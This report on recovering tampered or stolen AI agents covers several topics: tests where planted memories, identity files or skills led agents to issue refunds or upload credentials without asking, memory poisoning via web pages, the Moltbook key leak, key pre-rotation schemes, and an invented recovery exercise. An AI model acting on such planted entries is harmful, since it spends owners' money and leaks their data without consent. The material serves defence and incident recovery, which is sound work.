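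In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a working OpenClaw agent with access to email, files and a test account at the payment company Stripe. They tried 12 harmful scenarios, such as issuing refunds or forwarding confidential emails, and counted an attempt as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often that happened.

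| What the attacker had changed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

In one scenario, an agent's memory held a false record that its owner regularly issued batches of refunds. When the agent later received a request for "the usual refund pass", it issued the refunds without asking. In another, a false entry in the owner's profile listed the attacker's web address as a backup location, and the agent uploaded credentials there. The false entries made these requests look routine, though newer models may be more suspicious.

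Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Successful tampering fell from 87% of attempts to 5%, but successful legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to at most 13.2%, depending on the model. An owner could reasonably approve good updates by hand for a soul file that changes twice a year, but doing so would be tedious for a memory file that changes every day.

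### Choosing a clean restore point

A prompt is fairly easy to restore because people write it and seldom change it. The operator can keep every version in a system that records who changed what, and sign the approved one so that the agent's software refuses to load anything else. The operator has to keep the signing key where the agent can't reach it. It is unclear how many operators sign their prompts. Version records also need enforcement. xAI had a review process for prompt changes before the Grok incident, but whoever made the change bypassed it.

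Signing works less well for memory, because the agent writes new entries all the time. If the agent signs them itself, it will also sign whatever an attacker tricks it into remembering. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, a question about backups leads the agent to retrieve the note and send the user's data to the attacker. The paper proposes labeling each memory with its origin, so that a note based on an untrusted page remains untrusted however the agent rewrites it.

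The operator can also restore an older copy of the whole memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) proposes version control for this, and cites Google documentation for two existing features, one that keeps revisions of an agent's memories and one that rewinds a session. Choosing the date is difficult, as it is when revoking a signing key. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that a planted memory can have no effect until a related task comes up, so the last backup before the agent misbehaved may already contain it. A safe copy has to predate the intruder's first chance to write to the files or put text in front of the agent. Restoring that copy also erases everything useful the agent has learned since.

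Removing only the bad entries avoids that loss if it works. In the *MemSecBench* (2026) tests, 30.2% of repairs removed the planted memory but lost good ones with it, while 6.4% kept the good memories but left the planted one in place.

*memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory, reports a comparison of seven ways to clean up after an attacker had planted 30 entries. The score was

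recovery = (2 × E × U ÷ (E + U)) × R

where E measures how much of the planted material is gone, U how much useful memory remains and R how well the repair keeps the planted material from coming back, each from 0 to 1. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does erasing everything. A repair that removed 90% of the bad entries, kept 60% of the useful memory and let nothing return would score 0.72.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. Programs that scan entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, because they look for signs of an attack or leaked secrets and the planted entries were plausible falsehoods. An intruder who can edit the memory files directly may also be able to forge the source labels. After that kind of break-in, only a copy the intruder couldn't reach is safe.

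Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make it repeat actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the agent may resend a request or try to reuse a permission it has already used up. Of the 435 works the survey covers, only 27 offer any way to roll back, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires.

These findings suggest the following order of work when an intruder may have changed an agent's files:

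1. Stop the agent and keep a copy of its current files for investigators.
2. Establish the earliest time at which the intruder could have changed them, directly or through something the agent read.
3. Restore the prompt and identity files from an approved version that predates it, and have a person read every later change before accepting it.
4. Install skills and plugins again from versions known to be good, since a backup may contain the bad ones.
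5. Restore the memory from before that time. Add back later entries only if the owner can confirm them or their source is reliable.
6. Give the agent a record of payments, messages and other actions it has already completed, so that it doesn't repeat them.
7. Test it with dummy accounts, including requests similar to the ones that caused harm, and only then give it new credentials.

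## Issuing the new identity

A restored agent needs new credentials before it can go back to work, and whoever issues them needs to know that the request comes from the owner. This is hard to tell after a theft, because the thief may hold the same key, recovery codes and account details as the owner. WebOfTrust's *pre rotation*, a glossary entry on key management, warns that a thief can even use a stolen key to replace it with one of their own and take full control of the identity.

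The owner therefore needs a proof that the thief did not get, and has to arrange it before the theft.

### Moltbook, January 2026

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and earn votes called karma. When an agent registered, the site gave it an API key, a claim token that let a person claim ownership of the agent, and a verification code for that person to post on X.

On 31 January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million API keys, and that each agent's record listed its key beside the claim token and verification code, so the means of proving ownership had leaked with the key. The researchers first wrote to the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC, and the fourth round of repairs closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. The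 first repair hid the keys, but strangers could still edit posts for another hour and a quarter.

Closing the database did not cancel any key that somebody had already copied. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication Keys* reports that resetting the keys would lock out all the owners, because Moltbook had no web login or password recovery for them. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the flaw independently, suggested that Moltbook either let agents exchange an old key for a new one during a grace period or email new keys to the owners.

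If Moltbook had exchanged old keys for new ones, a thief could have obtained the new key by presenting the old one before the owner did. Issuing the new key by email is safer if the thief cannot read the owner's mailbox. But an intruder who could write to the database could also have replaced the owner's address with their own, so Moltbook would have needed to compare the addresses with a backup from before the exposure.

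Moltbook temporarily went offline and reset every agent's key, according to the trade publication VKTR. According to a proposed change to the site's code by the GitHub user hephaestus-forge-clawbot, the reset locked out dozens of agents that had no email address on file. These agents had no way to get a new key, and their owners couldn't register them again because the site had already tied the owners' X accounts to the locked agents.

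The proposal would have let an owner request a one-hour recovery link and then log in through X. The site would issue a new key only if the X account matched the one that had claimed the agent. An earlier proposal had taken the owner's X identity from the request, so anyone could have entered another person's.

It is unclear whether Moltbook adopted this code, but it did build something similar. Its instructions for agents, in a copy at SkillsCat's *moltbook*, describe a dashboard where owners can replace a lost or stolen key if they have verified an email address and an X account. An agent can help its owner set up this login, but only with a working API key, so an agent that is already locked out cannot help. Moltbook has also made the setup compulsory for at least some agents. One agent's activity log at ChatBotKit shows the site refusing every request that needed a key until the owner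 had completed the setup. Nobody appears to have published how many owners got their agents back after the reset.

### Proofs that a thief may not have

The simplest arrangement is a *root key* that the owner keeps offline and uses only to approve or revoke other keys. An intruder on a working server can steal the signing key but not the root key. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a white paper on identifiers that their owners control without a central registry, objects that a key reserved for replacing other keys also becomes exposed over time. Replacing it then requires another special key, which will eventually need replacing too.

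KERI's answer is *pre-rotation*, in which the owner commits to the next key before anyone has a reason to steal it:

1. The owner creates two key pairs, A and B. They publish A's public key and a hash of B's public key in the first entry of a log, and sign the entry with A. They store B's secret key where the working machine cannot reach it.
2. The owner signs everyday statements with A.
3. After a theft, the owner creates a third pair, C. They add a log entry that reveals B's public key and contains a hash of C's, and sign it with B.
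4. A relying party hashes B's public key and compares the result with the first entry. If the two match and the signature is correct, it accepts B from then on and stops accepting A.

A thief who has A can write an entry that names a key of their own, but that key's hash will not match the published one. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment* notes that the hash also hides B's public key until the rotation. This gives some protection against a future quantum computer that could calculate a secret key from a public one. Each committed key can authorise only one rotation. After B does so, it becomes the ordinary signing key and C becomes the committed key.

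Pre-rotation fails if the owner keeps A and B in the same password store. A thief who finds both can rotate to a key of their own, commit to another, and lock the owner out permanently. If the owner loses B, nobody can rotate. A relying party with an old copy of the log will keep accepting A, so the owner still has to tell relying parties about the rotation.

Dividing the authority among several people, as Sigstore does with its three-of-five root, protects against both theft and loss. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each of the five keys independently, the chance of getting the three needed is about 0.12%. That low figure depends on the keys being independent, and five keys on laptops managed by one administrator may all be stolen in the same attack. Trust over IP's *KERI V1.1* specification (January 2026) also lets signatures carry fractional weights. For example, two directors'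 signatures could count for a half each and two deputies' for a quarter each, with a total of one needed to rotate the keys.

The owner can also prove their identity through another channel, as owners on Moltbook now do through X. This works only if the thief does not control that channel and the issuer recorded it before the theft. Email is the usual choice, but *Account Recovery with Rotation Keys* (2026), a proposal for a social networking protocol, calls it precarious to rely on email during an incident. Owners may be locked out of their mailbox, share it with colleagues, or be unable to receive mail because of a fault in their domain's records.

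Many agents do not need this cryptography, because they belong to the organisation that runs the register. The Decentralized Identity Foundation notes that an administrator in such a system can restore an identity on their own authority. A company can do this for 50 agents in an afternoon, provided the intruder has not also gained administrator access.

### Keeping the identity or starting again

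*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that signs an identity card for each agent. The card ties the agent's public key and the most it can ever be permitted to do to its developer, the hash of its code, its operator and the environment where it runs. To replace a key, the system creates a new key pair, revokes the old card, and issues a new one with the same developer, code hash, operator and environment. It also ends the agent's open sessions.

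The owner's claim to the new card depends on the registry, which identifies the operator through a login with a company such as Google or GitHub. The rules for rotation don't specify what proof the operator must give. If the login is enough, a thief who takes over that account can get the new card. Zou and colleagues assume in their security analysis that nobody can extract an agent's secret key or compromise the registry's root key, so the analysis doesn't cover the theft that would make a rotation necessary.

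The operator may also be unable to keep the same four facts after some break-ins. If the intruder exploited a flaw in the agent's code, the operator has to repair the code, which changes its hash. The agent's identifier comes partly from its code package, so the repaired agent might need a new identifier too.

*ACE-GF* (Wang, 2026) builds an agent's identity on a random 256-bit number, the root. A one-way function combines the root with a label to produce each of the agent's keys, so someone who steals one key cannot work out the others. The program stores the root only in encrypted form and decrypts it with a passphrase when it needs a key. Changing the passphrase re-encrypts the same root, so the keys stay the same and relying parties have nothing to update.

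A thief who copied the old encrypted file and knows the old passphrase can still decrypt the root, even if the owner has since changed the passphrase. Wang acknowledges that the design offers no security after such a compromise. Once the root has leaked, the owner needs a new one, "that is, a new identity and migration of its assets". A thief who has only the file can try to guess the passphrase. With a billion equally likely possibilities and 1,000 guesses a second, this takes at most about 12 days. A version of the design that writes the encrypted root as 24 words has no room for a random value to make each file different, so a thief can test each guess against every stolen file at once.

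| What leaked | InterSAGE | ACE-GF |
|---|---|---|
| One of the agent's keys | A new key and card, with the same identity | A new key from the same root, under a new label |
| The operator's login or passphrase | The operator has to recover the login account first | A new passphrase helps only if every copy of the old file is gone |
| The root | The analysis assumes this does not happen | A new root and a new identity |

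A fixed root, like a fingerprint, can't be replaced once it is compromised. IETF's *KERI* (2023), an earlier draft of the specification, similarly concludes that if an identifier is permanently tied to one key pair, its owner must abandon it after a compromise. InterSAGE suits a provider with many agents better because its registry can survive the loss of any one key, but all the agents' identities then depend on that registry. An owner who prefers ACE-GF could prepare for a compromise by publishing the hash of a successor's public key in advance and storing the successor's root elsewhere.

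### What the successor inherits

An issuer also has to decide whether the new identity keeps the old one's reputation, permissions and history. The owner of a stolen agent has a fair claim to its reputation, having done nothing to lose it. If agents lose their standing when a theft is reported, some owners will not report thefts. Starting again can also limit what an agent can do. On Moltbook, for example, an agent in its first 24 hours cannot send private messages and may post only once every two hours.

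Dishonest operators could also use a fresh start to get rid of a bad record by claiming that somebody had stolen their agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register whose registrar knows the person behind each agent and can refuse to re-register anyone whose agents have been revoked. Automatic refusal would punish victims of theft, so the register would need to record why each agent was revoked.

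The argument against letting a new identity inherit the old one's record is that the thief may have written part of it. Wiz doubted the integrity of all of Moltbook's posts, votes and karma from the period of exposure. RNWY, which publishes trust scores for agents, instead argued from the incident that an agent's identity should rest on the history it builds up, because a credential can be copied. But a service still needs some credential to know which agent a history belongs to, and strangers could edit Moltbook's history as well as its keys.

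The new identity should probably inherit the whole history, with the period of exposure clearly marked, because investigators and customers need it. Reputation from before the theft can carry over if the agent is unchanged. If the operator has replaced its model or rewritten its instructions, the old score applies to a different agent. Permissions should carry over only if whoever granted them approves them again, because they trusted an agent that nobody had tampered with. This takes time, but it removes permissions that the agent no longer needs.

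### Telling everyone else

An owner may have to honour deals that other people make with the old identity before they learn it has been revoked. Revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that its *ostensible authority* can continue. This is the authority it appears to have because of how its principal, the person it acts for, has presented it. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who had not been told. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, contains a similar rule.

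Suppose a company's purchasing agent has ordered from the same supplier for a year. The company revokes its authority on Monday, the agent places another order on Tuesday, and the supplier learns of the revocation on Wednesday. The company may have to pay for Tuesday's order because the supplier didn't yet know about the revocation. This rule applies less clearly if a thief placed the order with a stolen key, because the company never appointed the thief. The result could then depend on the contract and on whether the company's conduct led the supplier to trust the key.

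A contract can settle much of this beforehand. It can require the supplier to check the agent's authority before each order, state that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the register records it, and decide who bears losses in between. A supplier that went ahead after a failed check would then struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. The company should keep a record of when it revoked the authority, when each partner's system received the revocation, and which requests it refused. For people who have no contract with the company, the legal effect of a register entry depends on legislation.

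A revocation notice should contain:

- the exact key, certificate or agent number that the owner has revoked, since a name alone may cover several;
- the time of the revocation, and the earliest time at which a thief could have used the credential;
- the reason, because a stolen key and a misbehaving agent call for different checks;
- the credentials that are still valid, so that recipients don't shut out everything the owner runs;
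- the replacement, or a statement that there is none yet;
- what recipients should do, such as deleting stored tokens and reviewing orders since a certain hour;
- a serial number and the time of the next update, so that nobody can pass off an old notice as the latest;
- a contact for disputed transactions that recipients already know from earlier dealings.

A thief could also send a notice, falsely claiming that the owner's genuine key is compromised and offering the thief's key as its replacement. The owner should therefore sign the real notice with a key that the thief could not have reached, and recipients should check the signature using a public key they obtained before the incident. The notice should never ask anybody to send in an old credential.

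### A worked recovery

Larkmere is an invented provider, and all the events and figures in this example are made up.

Larkmere publishes three models for download, A, B and C, and signs each with a separate key. An offline root key certifies and revokes these signing keys, and any three of five directors can use it together. The company also runs 400 agents, each of which uses its own key to get tokens that last one hour. Customers' programs download a signed list of valid signing keys and refuse to install a model if their copy is more than 24 hours old.

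At 02:00 on a Monday, an intruder breaks into the server that prepares releases and copies model A's signing key and a file containing all 400 agents' keys. The signing keys for models B and C are in a hardware module, which signs files for the server but never reveals the keys. At 09:00 an engineer notices an agent logging in from an unfamiliar address. The hours in the table start from then.

| Hour | Step | What is still unsafe |
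|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The engineer confirms the theft | Everything the intruder reached |
| 0:15 | Larkmere stops all signing, suspends the 400 registrations and isolates the server | Tokens from before 0:15, open sessions and anything signed with key A |
| 0:30 | Staff phone partners on numbers agreed in advance and ask them to refuse all agents | Partners who have not answered, and any message offering a new key |
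| 1:15 | The last old token expires | Sessions that services do not recheck, and queued jobs |
| 2:00 | Larkmere ends the sessions and cancels the jobs | Anything signed with key A |
| 4:00 | Three directors revoke key A and certify a replacement made on a clean machine | Every program, since none has the new list yet |
| 4:30 | Larkmere publishes the new list and a notice signed with the root key | Programs that still have the old list |
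| 6:00 | Staff compare all releases of model A with offline copies and sign them again | Programs that still have the old list |
| 8:00 | Ten agents receive new keys on rebuilt machines, and the others follow in batches | Any agent whose files the intruder changed |
| 20:00 | 363 agents are working again, and 37 with unexplained changes stay suspended | Programs that still have the old list |
| 28:30 | The last copies of the old list become too old to use | False models that users have already installed, and users who never check |
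| 72:00 | Of the 37, 32 return with memory restored from before the break-in, and Larkmere retires five | Earlier actions by the thief that nobody has found yet |

The stolen agent keys were usable for up to 8 hours and 15 minutes. The theft went unnoticed for seven hours, the suspension came 15 minutes later, and the last token had another hour to run. Earlier detection would reduce this total far more than shorter token lifetimes would. Key A was usable for up to 35 and a half hours, because detection took seven hours, publication took another four and a half, and the slowest programs took 24 more to refresh the list. Requiring programs to refresh the list every six hours would reduce the total to 17 and a half hours.

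Larkmere keeps the keys for B and C because the module's log, which the intruder could not edit, shows no signatures since the previous Friday. The directors revoke key A from its date of issue, so programs with the new list reject even genuine copies of model A between 4:30 and 6:00.

Suspending all 400 agents is expensive and leaves some customers without theirs for most of a day. Larkmere has seen only one agent misused, but the intruder copied every key and could have used any agent left running.

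Larkmere then checks that the old credentials no longer work. It keeps a harmless test agent connected to every service for this purpose.

1. At 0:20, a script asks for a new token with each of the 400 old agent keys. All 400 requests should fail.
2. After 1:15, staff try the test agent's old token at every service. After 2:00, they try the sessions it had left open.
3. After 28:30, they try to install a harmless file signed with key A, using the programs that customers use. They repeat this on a computer that has been offline since before 4:30, which should refuse because its list is too old.
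4. They repeat each test with a new credential, or with a file signed by the new key, once these are available. This should succeed. If it fails too, the earlier refusal may only mean that the service was down.
5. Somebody outside the recovery team receives a copy of everything the intruder took and tries to obtain a replacement key with it. Larkmere should refuse. An exchange of old keys for new ones, as O'Reilly suggested for Moltbook, would fail this test at the first attempt.
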